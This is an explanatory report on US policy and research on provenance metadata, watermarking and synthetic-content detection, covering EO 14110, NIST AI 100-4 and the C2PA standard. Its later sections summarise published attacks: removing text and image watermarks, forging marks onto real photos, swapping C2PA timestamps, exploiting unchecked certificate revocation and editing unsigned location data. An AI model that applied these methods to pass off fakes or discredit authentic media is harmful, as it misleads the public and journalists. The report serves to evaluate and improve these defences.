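# Content authentication, provenance data tracking and synthetic content detection in US AI policy

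## What the terms mean in Executive Order 14110 and NIST AI 100-4

Generative AI systems can make images, audio, video and text that people struggle to distinguish from recorded or human-made content. Two kinds of technical tools address this problem. Provenance data tracking means recording where a piece of content came from, usually when someone makes or edits it, so that later viewers can check the record. Synthetic content detection means examining existing content to judge whether an algorithm made it. US policy documents also use the term "content authentication" for showing that content is genuine, though its meaning varies between documents.

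Two documents set most of this vocabulary. President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which covered AI policy across the federal government, on 30 October 2023. Its section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content. That section directed federal agencies and placed no duty on the companies that build AI models or run social media platforms. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) in November 2024. The report surveys the available techniques without endorsing any product, and it has no legal force.

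### Section 4.5 and the order's definitions

In the order's general principles, the administration promises to help develop labelling and provenance mechanisms so that Americans can tell AI-made content from other content. To that end, Section 4.5 aims to foster ways of identifying and labelling what AI systems produce, whoever runs them, and to establish the authenticity and provenance of the federal government's own digital content, "both synthetic and not synthetic". Labelling helps viewers who suspect that a picture is AI-made, while authentication helps those who want to rely on government content, such as an evacuation notice that appears to come from a federal agency.

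To begin the work, section 4.5(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on existing and potential standards and techniques for six purposes:

- authenticating content and tracking its provenance;
- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks;
- detecting synthetic content;
- stopping generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent;
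- testing the software that does these things;
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content, a phrase the order does not explain.

The Secretary's report was to go to the national security adviser and to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. NIST's *Synthetic Content* web page describes AI 100-4 as a contribution to that report. The order set out three further steps. Under 4.5(b), the Commerce Department had 180 days after the report to write guidance on existing tools for authentication and detection. Under 4.5(c), OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish. Under 4.5(d), the council that writes federal purchasing rules had to "consider amending" them in light of that guidance, with no deadline. If each office had taken all the time allowed, OMB's instructions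 would have arrived in June 2025, about five months after the rescission. Only those instructions would have required labels on actual content, and they would have applied only to content the government published.

Section 3(ee) of the order defines synthetic content as information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI", and lists images, videos, audio clips and text as examples. Content can meet this definition without any intent to deceive, and heavy edits made with conventional software count too. The order does not specify how heavy an edit must be to count as significant. NIST quoted the definition with "altered" in place of "modified", then narrowed its own attention to AI changes that affect how people interpret the content. If someone removes an object from a photograph and has an AI tool fill the gap, most of the picture is still real, and NIST concedes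 that whether such a change is substantial may be subjective.

The two documents define watermarking differently. Section 3(gg) of the order defines it as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI" to verify the output's authenticity or something about its history. This excludes a hidden mark in a real photograph. NIST's glossary cites the order as its source but drops the restriction to AI outputs, so a watermark can be in any image, text, audio or video. NIST's definition is closer to established usage: photo agencies have long stamped logos across their previews, and broadcasters embed ownership data in television signals. It also suits the order's own plans better, because an agency that protected its genuine photographs with a hidden mark would be watermarking under NIST's definition but not under the order's.

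### NIST's taxonomy

The order does not define provenance, authenticity or content authentication, although section 4.5 depends on all three. NIST AI 100-4 organizes the terminology under "digital content transparency", which covers both recording where content came from and what happened to it, and letting people consult that record. NIST divides this into two technical branches.

Provenance data tracking has two methods, watermarking and metadata recording. A watermark is part of the content, in the pixels, the sound samples or the choice of words. People can see or hear an overt watermark but need software to detect a covert one. Metadata is descriptive information, such as the time, author, tool and edits, stored in the same file as the content or in a separate repository. Whoever records metadata can add a cryptographic signature, which reveals later changes to what they signed. Both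 methods work for real and synthetic material, so a camera can record that it took a picture and an image generator can record that it made one.

There are three types of synthetic content detection. Provenance data detection checks for recorded watermarks and metadata. Automated content-based detection checks for traces left by generation or editing, such as shadows that do not match the light. Human-assisted detection adds crowd workers or experts to the automated tools. This assumes that people can spot synthetic content, but NIST cites mixed evidence on that, including a 2024 study of audio, images and video in which people performed near chance.

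A watermark detector belongs to both provenance data tracking and synthetic content detection. A covert watermark is useless without a program that can find it, so anyone who builds a watermarking scheme also has to build a detector. NIST classifies embedding the watermark as tracking and reading it as detection, and acknowledges the overlap. One odd result is that software that reads a signed record on a real photograph also counts as synthetic content detection, because its result helps classify the photograph as not synthetic. Forensic researchers sometimes divide the methods differently, in a way that keeps a watermark and its detector together. They call a method active if it relies on recorded provenance data, and passive if it examines the content without assuming that anyone has marked it.

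NIST's scheme largely excludes educational, regulatory and market measures that might make people use the tools. It also largely excludes a technique in which an AI company keeps a copy of everything its model generates and checks suspect files against that archive. NIST judged that researchers had not yet sufficiently studied how well this technique works or how it affects privacy.

In the final report, content authentication is the use of provenance data to determine that content is authentic, which the glossary defines as "not synthetic". ITI, a technology trade association, used the phrase in nearly the reverse sense when it told NIST that its members were using content authentication and provenance techniques to help people identify AI-generated content. NIST's April 2024 draft had applied the term to all digital content, with "authentic" meaning that nobody had altered the content,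 or at least that its appearance or meaning had not changed.

NIST's narrow sense of content authentication fits the order poorly. Suppose the Forest Service publishes an AI-drawn poster about campfires and signs the file. The poster really does come from the Forest Service, so it meets the glossary's separate entry for authenticity, which concerns being genuine and having a trustworthy source. But content authentication in the narrow sense cannot apply, because the poster is synthetic. Section 4.5 of the order was plainly meant to cover such a poster, since it refers to both synthetic and non-synthetic government content. Readers of this literature therefore have to work out whether "authentic" means "from the stated source", "unaltered" or "not made by AI".

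### Three pictures of a flood

A hypothetical example shows how the terms cover different things. Three pictures circulate after a river floods a town. A federal emergency agency publishes a photograph with signed metadata that gives the agency's name and the time. An advertising firm makes an image with a commercial generator that embeds a covert watermark. Someone else runs an image model at home with the watermarking code switched off and posts the result.

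| | Agency's signed photograph | Watermarked AI image | Unmarked AI image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content? | No, unless edits changed it significantly | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance data | Signer, time, any recorded edits | The generator's mark, perhaps with further data | None |
| Content authentication (NIST's sense) | Possible, if the viewer trusts the signer | Ruled out, because the image is synthetic | Ruled out, and no data to consult |
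| Provenance data detection | Finds the signed metadata | Finds the watermark, with some risk of error | Finds nothing |
| Content-based detection | An estimate, which may wrongly flag it | An estimate, which may miss it | An estimate, and the only automated evidence |
| Is the claim made with it true? | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The last row is the same throughout because provenance, authenticity and truth are separate. Provenance is the history of the file. The unmarked image has a history too, but nobody recorded it. Authenticity is a conclusion that someone draws from evidence about that history, for instance that the photograph came from the agency. Truth applies to the claim that people make with the picture. The agency's photograph could show last year's flood above a caption about this year's, and the signature would still be valid. The advertising firm's image could accurately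 illustrate how high the water rose. NIST makes the same distinction when it warns that authentic content can mislead, and that technical checks can lend false credibility to a legitimate picture used out of context.

Even on the narrower question of origin, a signature proves less than many viewers would assume. NIST compares it to notarisation, in that it shows the signer attested to this metadata at a given time. Cryptography cannot show whether the metadata is accurate. The signer may be mistaken, and a camera may sign a photograph that its built-in AI has already retouched.

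Missing data is a bigger difficulty. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, sometimes to protect users' privacy. Once someone reposts the agency's photograph on such a platform, a search for provenance data may find nothing, just as it would for the home-made fake. NIST suggests that the absence of provenance data could become informative, at least in some contexts, if such data became so common that viewers expected it. But in late 2024 NIST thought that most of the techniques might be years from widespread use on mobile devices, and that the effectiveness of many had yet to be fully examined. The order's promise that Americans would be able to tell AI content from the rest is thus weakest for unmarked images, which viewers can judge only by a detector's estimate or a human guess.

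NIST cites research in which people trusted honest media less when its provenance information was marked as incomplete or falsified than when they saw no provenance information. NIST infers that showing people flawed provenance information could be worse than showing them none. If that effect is widespread, a broken signature on the agency's photograph could leave the agency worse off than no signature.

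### Where the words came from, and what commenters wanted changed

Much of the vocabulary predates the order. Many detection methods come from media forensics, which dealt with doctored images before generative AI. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had run a programme called Semantic Forensics to detect falsified media, trace its source and classify the intent behind it. Other terms came from computer security. NIST adapted its definition of provenance data tracking from its own security publications, and it took "authentication" from a federal standard, where the word means verifying the identity of a user, process or device. This origin helps explain the trouble with "content authentication", which in AI 100-4 is about whether AI made something. In industry, Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, which provides open-source software for C2PA, a specification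 for signed provenance metadata. Congress had used similar language in the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, which became law in December 2020 and directed federal science agencies to support research on "manipulated or synthesized content".

NIST posted its draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. It lists nearly fifty submissions, including those from C2PA, Adobe, the RAND Corporation, Lockheed Martin and Queer in AI. Some of the requests were about the terms. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups, wanted NIST to distinguish consistently between indirect disclosure, which machines read, and direct disclosure, which people see. It argued that a hidden record informs an audience only after someone turns it into a visible label. The final report mentions both terms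 as alternative names, but NIST kept tracking and detection as its organising categories. The Partnership also asked how people can know that they are dealing with a real human, a question outside the taxonomy.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), asked for a standing process to coordinate AI developers, platforms, researchers and users because, it argued, no single company could make labelling work at scale. It counted eight calls for further research in the draft and asked NIST to name who should give independent researchers data. It also asked NIST to treat child sexual abuse material separately from non-consensual intimate imagery, because an image seldom shows whether the adult in it consented. The final report still discusses the two together under each technique, though it repeats the point about consent. The Future of Privacy Forum warned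 in a May 2024 letter that a record of a file's origins can expose personal information to people its owner never meant to reach. M3AAWG, an industry working group against online abuse, was more critical and thought the draft mainly described "stop-gap measures" that could not adequately reduce the risk.

Verance (2024), a company that sells watermarking technology, asked NIST to give non-synthetic media equal weight and argued that forging a provenance mark does more harm than removing one. It reasoned that once real and AI-made content routinely carried labels, an unlabelled picture would only look suspicious, while a forged label could make disinformation appear to come from a trusted source. Verance has a commercial interest in wider marking, but the argument is sound for government content, where an impostor wants to look official. It is weaker for AI output, because someone who wants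 a generated image to pass as a photograph only needs to strip the watermark, which works as long as unlabelled pictures arouse no suspicion. The final report discusses removal and forgery under separate headings and does not rank them.

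## Watermarks and detectors: proofs and laboratory tests

A watermark detector can raise far fewer false alarms than a content-based detector, because the watermark's designer can choose a pattern that almost never occurs by chance.

### Text watermarks

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would do equally well, and a text watermark hides its pattern in such choices. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that works like this:

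1. The software combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens, so that the model draws them more often.
4. The model draws a token, and the next step begins with a new split.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key lands on the green list only by chance, so the test measures how far the count exceeds what chance would give:

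z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens, and g the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 90 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag text as watermarked when z exceeds 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unmarked passages. In this example, 75 green tokens would be enough to flag the passage.

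In the designers' own test, on about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each, the detector caught 98.4%. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text that the model had memorised. After "Barack", the next token is nearly always "Obama", whichever list it is on, and a line of standard computer code is just as predictable. If a human writer keeps using a phrase that happens to be green, the green count rises and the detector may wrongly flag the text, so the designers suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

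Google's SynthID-Text also relies on a key and the preceding tokens, but it picks each token through a tournament among candidates instead of raising scores. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company uses such a mark. Anthropic describes its model Claude Fable 5.1 as watermarked, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to confirm without the key that the model carries a version of SynthID-Text. The study used a published test that prompts a model for the same arbitrary choice, such as one fruit out of four, after many different strings of digits, and checks whether its preferences shift with the digits. The test found no such shift in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on two sibling models that were presumably unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, in a pattern that broke the test's preset rules, and an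 open model with no watermark showed a shift just as large. When Anthropic later listed the siblings as marked, one of them began to show the same shift without refusing any requests. That favours a real watermark, but the episode suggests that an auditor without the key still relies heavily on the company's own statements.

### Image watermarks

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarking system that Google uses on all its AI-generated imagery, more than ten billion images and video frames by then. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels of a finished image to add the mark. Another, the decoder, scores any image on whether the mark is present. In training, software applies random edits such as crops, compression and colour changes to both marked and unmarked images. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes while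 keeping the encoder's changes too small to notice. After training, engineers choose a score threshold that gives the false alarm rate they want.

The encoder works on any finished image, so one scheme can cover every generator a company runs. Specialists call such marks post-hoc. Other schemes add the mark during generation. Tree-Ring, for example, produces a picture whose content differs somewhat from what the model would have made without the mark.

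Watermark designers have to trade off how much information the mark carries (its capacity, or payload), how much it distorts the image, and how well it survives editing. A stronger change to the pixels is easier to find after compression but also easier to see. A longer payload, which might identify the model or the user, has to fit into the same small change, so each bit becomes more fragile. In Google's comparison, an academic scheme called StegaStamp withstood noise and compression almost perfectly, but human raters found more visible flaws in its images than in those of any other scheme. Logos and line drawings are especially hard to watermark because they have little texture to hide a mark in.

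### What the impossibility proofs assume

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that under two assumptions no generative model can have a "strong" watermark, meaning one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without seriously damaging the content. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the prompt as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and can together lead to almost any other good response. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of all good responses, so an attacker who makes enough of these changes will probably reach one the detector does not flag, without knowing the key or even which scheme the company uses.

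The theorem depends most on its second assumption. This assumption is plausible for essays, because there are countless ways to write a good one. It fails for a prompt with a single correct answer, but such an answer cannot carry a watermark anyway. The theorem also guarantees the attacker only an equally good output, which may not resemble the original. That is enough for a student who wants any essay worth the same grade. A hoaxer who needs a particular face in a particular scene has fewer acceptable outputs, though a stricter definition of quality can cover that case too.

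The proof does not cover "weak" watermarks, which are only meant to survive a stated list of edits. Zhang and colleagues consider these useful for keeping AI output out of training data and for making misuse less convenient, but not for stopping a determined attacker. They tested their argument by attacking three text schemes with Llama 2. Average z-scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low for even a lenient detector to flag. GPT-4's comparisons of the texts before and after the attack favored the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1.

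A narrower proof needs weaker assumptions about the attacker. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, considered marks that move an image's pixels by no more than a fixed distance Δ. If someone adds random noise of size σ to the image's representation and has a generative model rebuild the picture, then any detector with false alarm rate a must miss at least this share of the marked images:

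Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − LΔ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and L measures how much of the mark carries over into the representation. In one experiment LΔ/σ was about 0.86, which means that a detector with 1% false alarms must miss at least 93% of marked images, whatever its design. A second theorem, on image quality, shows that if the model can rebuild an unmarked picture well from noise, it can do nearly as well with a marked one.

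In tests on photographs and AI images, Zhao and colleagues removed three of four pixel-level marks from at least 98% of images. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, took heavier noise, which degrades the image more, as the formula predicts for a larger Δ. The proof does not cover Tree-Ring, because Tree-Ring changes the picture by more than a small pixel distance, and it resisted their attacks. They recommended that research shift towards marks of this kind. The more general proof still applies to Tree-Ring wherever that proof's assumptions hold.

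### Removal in competition and in deployed systems

The largest public test was a competition to remove watermarks from images, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. It drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* by Ding, An and colleagues. The organisers told contestants in one track which watermarking methods they had used, and gave those in the other no information. Each track had 300 images. Entries were scored on how many images a detector still recognised as watermarked at a 0.1% false alarm rate, and on how much quality the images had lost. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of images while keeping visual quality high.

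The winning team did better still, leaving detectable watermarks on 3.7% of images when it knew the watermarking methods and 4.3% when it did not (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*). In the track where the methods were known, half of the images carried a variant of Tree-Ring, and the team defeated both it and StegaStamp. The variant was therefore not safe in practice, even though the proof for pixel-level watermarks does not cover it. The attacks in that track reduced image quality somewhat. The images scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, although the team describes the differences as barely perceptible. Contestants could also check their scores up to five times a day, feedback that an attacker may lack when a company keeps its detector private.

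None of those marks was a major company's current system. *MarkNull* (2026) reports tests of SynthID-Image on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 model. The mark survived one of the simpler attacks but failed against more advanced ones. This is weaker evidence than the competition because the sample was small and the researchers, who had no access to Google's detection code, asked the Gemini chatbot whether the mark was present. When The Intercept (2026) used Gemini in the same way on a doctored photograph that the White House had posted, it got contradictory answers. Some of the apparent removals could therefore be Gemini's errors.

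Text watermarks have fared no better. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang) proves that one of SynthID-Text's detection scores, an average over the rounds of its tournament, becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. The paper also presents an attack that the researchers say breaks the watermark completely. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues consider all text watermarks vulnerable to paraphrasing and less reliable on short passages, and they left text out of their main analysis partly for that reason. There is less evidence on audio. Gowal and colleagues expect their conclusions about threats and deployment to apply to it, but they tested only images.

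### Forged marks and false alarms

Verance had warned NIST about watermark forgery, and recent experiments suggest that it takes little effort. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025) copied marks from several post-hoc schemes onto other images. They needed one marked image for each forgery and no knowledge of the watermarking model. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes how forgery could be misused by putting an AI watermark on an authentic photograph so that people dismiss it as fake. Young and colleagues call this kind of manipulation a "reversal" attack because it makes real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real.

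Many marks can be forged by copying them from one picture to another, because the same pattern works on any picture. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ties the mark cryptographically to the image's content, so a mark copied onto a different picture fails verification. *Reject and Report* proposes marks that make forgeries recognisable as forgeries. Both are research designs, and if a company adopted either, its older content would still be in circulation with the earlier marks.

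An attacker can also use a public detector to check whether an attack has worked. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as multiple marks or unique keys, before making a detector public. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the tool bars bulk queries, which limits this kind of trial and error. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Five disputed cases cannot give an error rate, and the denials do not prove that the images were untouched, but the cases matter because voters and journalists would want to check politicians' pictures.

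### Ordinary sharing

Defenders of watermarks reply that most people who share a picture are not trying to remove its watermark. They screenshot or crop the picture, or upload it to a platform that compresses it. A watermark that survives those steps can still label a lot of synthetic content, even if an expert could erase it.

Google has strong evidence that SynthID survives common edits. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 of them, including rotation, noise, overlays and compression, to 10,000 photographs. They tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with the detector set to a 0.1% false alarm rate. It detected 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best competing scheme reached 90.62% and 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, however, and the comparison included no deliberate attempts to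 defeat the mark. Gowal and colleagues themselves write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, so their result is compatible with the failures in *MarkNull*.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), which used a mark from Meta, also treats watermarks as persistent under standard editing, to the point that they can contradict the signed metadata on the same file. Outside the laboratory, The Next Web reported in *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* that the SynthID mark on a fabricated image of Senator Mitch McConnell was still readable after screenshots and reposts on several platforms. The image had spread in 2026 after he went to hospital. This one success is weak evidence of how often marks survive, because a hoax whose author had removed the mark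 would not have become a SynthID story.

### Detectors for unmarked content

Developers usually train content-based detectors on real and synthetic examples, from which the detectors learn differences in texture, lighting, sound or word choice. A detector may miss content from a new generator that doesn't leave the traces it learned. Detection also gets harder as generators improve, because their output becomes more like real content. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs from 2023 that detection of unwatermarked text must get worse as AI and human writing become statistically more alike.

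Early text detectors performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that several were biased against people writing in a second language, and OpenAI's advice to teachers that such detectors do not work. Goedecke, a software engineer, explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) that even a company that tested text against its own models would raise too many false alarms, because people can easily write like Claude by accident. They are much less likely to reproduce a watermark that way.

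A more recent University of Edinburgh study, led by Kai Yao and Marc Juárez, tested whether model fingerprints, the invisible traces that can show which generator made an image, withstand deliberate attack. The university's *Deepfake detection methods vulnerable to attack* describes simulated attacks on 12 image generators, with attackers ranging from people with full access to the generator to people with no special access. In the study, attackers could remove the fingerprints or alter them so that an image seemed to come from a different company's model. Identifying unmarked content by its fingerprints thus has the same two problems as watermarking, removal and forgery. Human judgement is a doubtful fallback, given the near-chance results in the 2024 study that NIST cited.

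Even a detector that performs well in tests can mislead when synthetic content is rare. Suppose a platform scans a million images with a detector that catches 95% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The results depend heavily on how many of the images are synthetic:

| | 1% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Correct alarms | 9,500 | 475,000 |
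| False alarms | 49,500 | 25,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 95% |

In the first case, about five out of six alarms are for real images. The detector is the same in both columns, so a tool that helps a fact-checker review suspicious pictures could be useless for automatically labeling everything people upload. For nine in ten alarms to be correct in the first case, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

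Google tested SynthID at that rate. If all 10,000 synthetic images carried its mark and had gone through only ordinary edits, the watermark detector would find nearly all of them and raise about 990 false alarms, so roughly 91% of its alarms would be correct. If only half of the synthetic images carried the mark, the detector would miss the other 5,000.

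## Signed metadata: audits of the C2PA specification, products and platforms

Signed metadata can hold a detailed account of how a file was made and edited, while an invisible watermark usually has room for little more than an identifier. The leading standard, C2PA, is named after the industry group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose participants include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The public knows C2PA records as Content Credentials.

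### One photograph's path through C2PA

Suppose an employee of the emergency agency photographs the flooded town with a camera that supports C2PA.

1. The camera's software writes statements about the picture, such as the device, the time and the fact that a camera captured it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if any of the bytes it covers change, and adds this to the statements.
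3. It signs the statements with a secret key. The signed block is the manifest, which travels inside the file along with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner.
4. In most cases an outside server, the timestamp authority, also signs a record of when it saw the signature.
5. When someone later opens the picture in a validator, the program checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

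If the employee then crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor adds a new manifest that refers to the first.

A valid result shows that the holder of the key signed the statements in the metadata and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. But false statements can also pass validation, for instance when someone steals the key or tricks the camera.

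The hash also stops matching if a platform recompresses the photograph, because this changes the file's bytes even if nobody can see a difference. C2PA therefore also allows a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance to link to a manifest stored elsewhere. This link survives recompression, but an attacker may be able to craft a different picture that matches the same manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the design cannot stop anyone from deleting a manifest.

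### An independent audit

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies C2PA products. They also built a formal model of the protocol to search systematically for ways an attacker could interfere with it. They concluded that C2PA meets neither of its own security goals, which are to reveal tampering with the manifest and with the protected parts of the file. They also concluded that it fails to meet three other goals they consider essential: agreement on when someone signed, agreement between validators, and protection of the whole file.

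One of the eleven authors, Edward Zieglar, works at the National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, has been evaluating C2PA since 2021 and wrote a competing specification, so he has a stake in the outcome. But several of the findings are demonstrations that others can repeat with a file and a public validator, and a photographer outside the team discovered the flaw behind the best-known demonstration.

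That case began in August 2025, when Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. The photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to make the camera's multiple exposure mode sign pictures that the camera had not taken. Horshack later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and moved to revoke the certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this was not enough because cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, and validators did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced the check, the images correctly failed.

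Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits requires the validator to query a server about a particular certificate, which can reveal what the viewer is looking at. The auditors note that downloading a full list of revoked certificates would be more private, but the specification forbids it. They consider the optional check the most damaging weakness because it defeats all five goals. Someone with a stolen key can sign anything, and many validators will accept it even after the theft is known.

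An attacker can remove a timestamp and attach another, because the timestamp refers to the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. In the formal model, signer and validator reliably agree on the statements in a manifest but not on the trusted time. If the timestamp authority is honest, the replacement can only be later than the original, because the authority certifies the current time. A later timestamp could still help someone pass off footage of last year's flood as this year's, unless viewers also check the capture date in the signed statements. The auditors suggest moving evidence of the time into the signed part.

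C2PA lets a signer leave certain bytes of a file unprotected, partly so that people can later delete private details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS coordinates unprotected. The auditors changed the coordinates in a signed photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. The location of the agency's flood photograph matters about as much as the image. The auditors propose additional signatures that would let people delete such data without leaving it open to alteration.

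Signatures can also stop validating when nobody has changed the file. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed in at least two public validators a year later. The auditors attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, although C2PA intended manifests to remain valid after their certificates expire. The trust lists were changing in the same period. Quinn (2025), of the news standards body IPTC, reported that C2PA would freeze its interim list on 1 January 2026 and that the certificates on it would eventually expire. A signature that validates for only a year doesn't last long enough for an election office, because federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

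Certification has not prevented these problems. According to the audit, the certification programme relies largely on companies' own reports of compliance, does not examine how a product works or its source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. In a talk on the same research, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) said the Pixel 10 complied with the specification and had the programme's highest assurance level. Yet its first version left important metadata, including standard camera data (EXIF), out of the signed statements.

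### Fixes since the audit

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of the auditors' suggestions. C2PA says version 2.3 updated data validation and tamper detection. It also introduced certificates that reflect how secure the signing device or service is, so a validator can treat a signature from a protected data centre differently from one made on an offline camera. This addresses part of the complaint about certification, but it concerns products that sign, and validators were responsible for many of the failures.

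Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and, according to the audit, resolved none of the remaining concerns. In October, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that public validators still passed a photograph altered after signing.

The audit recommends against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The case for this is strong, especially where someone has a motive to cheat, but weaker for everyday labelling, where an AI company signs its own output and the user has no reason to interfere. The underlying cryptography held up in the audit, and the auditors call C2PA a promising idea. Most of the repairs they propose concern rules and software defaults.

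### Valid signatures on misleading statements

Better validators would not help when a signer omits information. C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested what happens when a manifest omits this disclosure but the image's watermark identifies it as AI-generated.

The researchers generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and added an invisible watermark from Meta. They signed one set of copies with an honest manifest that named the AI model, and another with a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. Both manifests were cryptographically valid. When the researchers submitted an example of each to the public Content Credentials Verify site, it identified the first as AI-generated and showed the second as edited by a person. The only warning was about the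 researchers' home-made certificate, and it would not have appeared if they had used a certificate from a recognised authority.

The proposed remedy is for software to read both signals and compare them. If the manifest is valid but does not disclose the use of AI, and the detector finds an AI watermark, the software reports a contradiction. In a test on 3,500 images, 2,000 of which had the misleading manifest, the joint check classified every image correctly. Some of the 2,000 had first been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

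The watermark accounts for much of the perfect score. It carries 256 bits, and the detector required 75% of them to match. An unmarked image would match about half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it is practically impossible for one to reach the threshold by accident. Even the worst-affected marked image matched 90% of the bits. But the researchers controlled both the signing and the detector, used only one kind of watermark, and included no camera photographs. If an attacker removes the watermark first, there is no longer any evidence to contradict the manifest.

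Someone could also make the joint check report a contradiction by copying an AI watermark onto the agency's signed photograph. The check can show that the two signals disagree, but someone has to work out which is wrong. It would still catch careless or lazy deception with little extra work, since both kinds of software already exist. The researchers knew of no deployed system that compared the two signals.

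### Which combinations Microsoft trusts

In a study by Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, Young and colleagues considered such a combination of three tools: a C2PA manifest, an invisible watermark that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, and a fingerprint. Software computes the fingerprint from the picture's appearance, without adding anything to the file, and looks for a similar one in a database. The researchers examined 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce and judged 20 good enough for high confidence. The top two rows of this table summarize those 20.

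| What the checks find | Confidence in the recorded provenance |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash does not match | Low, because someone has changed the content |
| No manifest or readable watermark, but a similar fingerprint | Lowest, and useful mainly to investigators |
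| None of these | No basis for a conclusion |

The standard is hard to meet because it requires a matching hash. If a platform removes an AI image's manifest and recompresses the image, the watermark may well survive, as it did in Google's tests of ordinary edits, but the hash will not match and the result falls to the third row. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results, or at least separate the others clearly. If tools showed only high-confidence results, they would display no provenance for many reposted images, even when a detector could read the watermarks. Microsoft accepts this drawback because a weak result that looks certain could mislead people.

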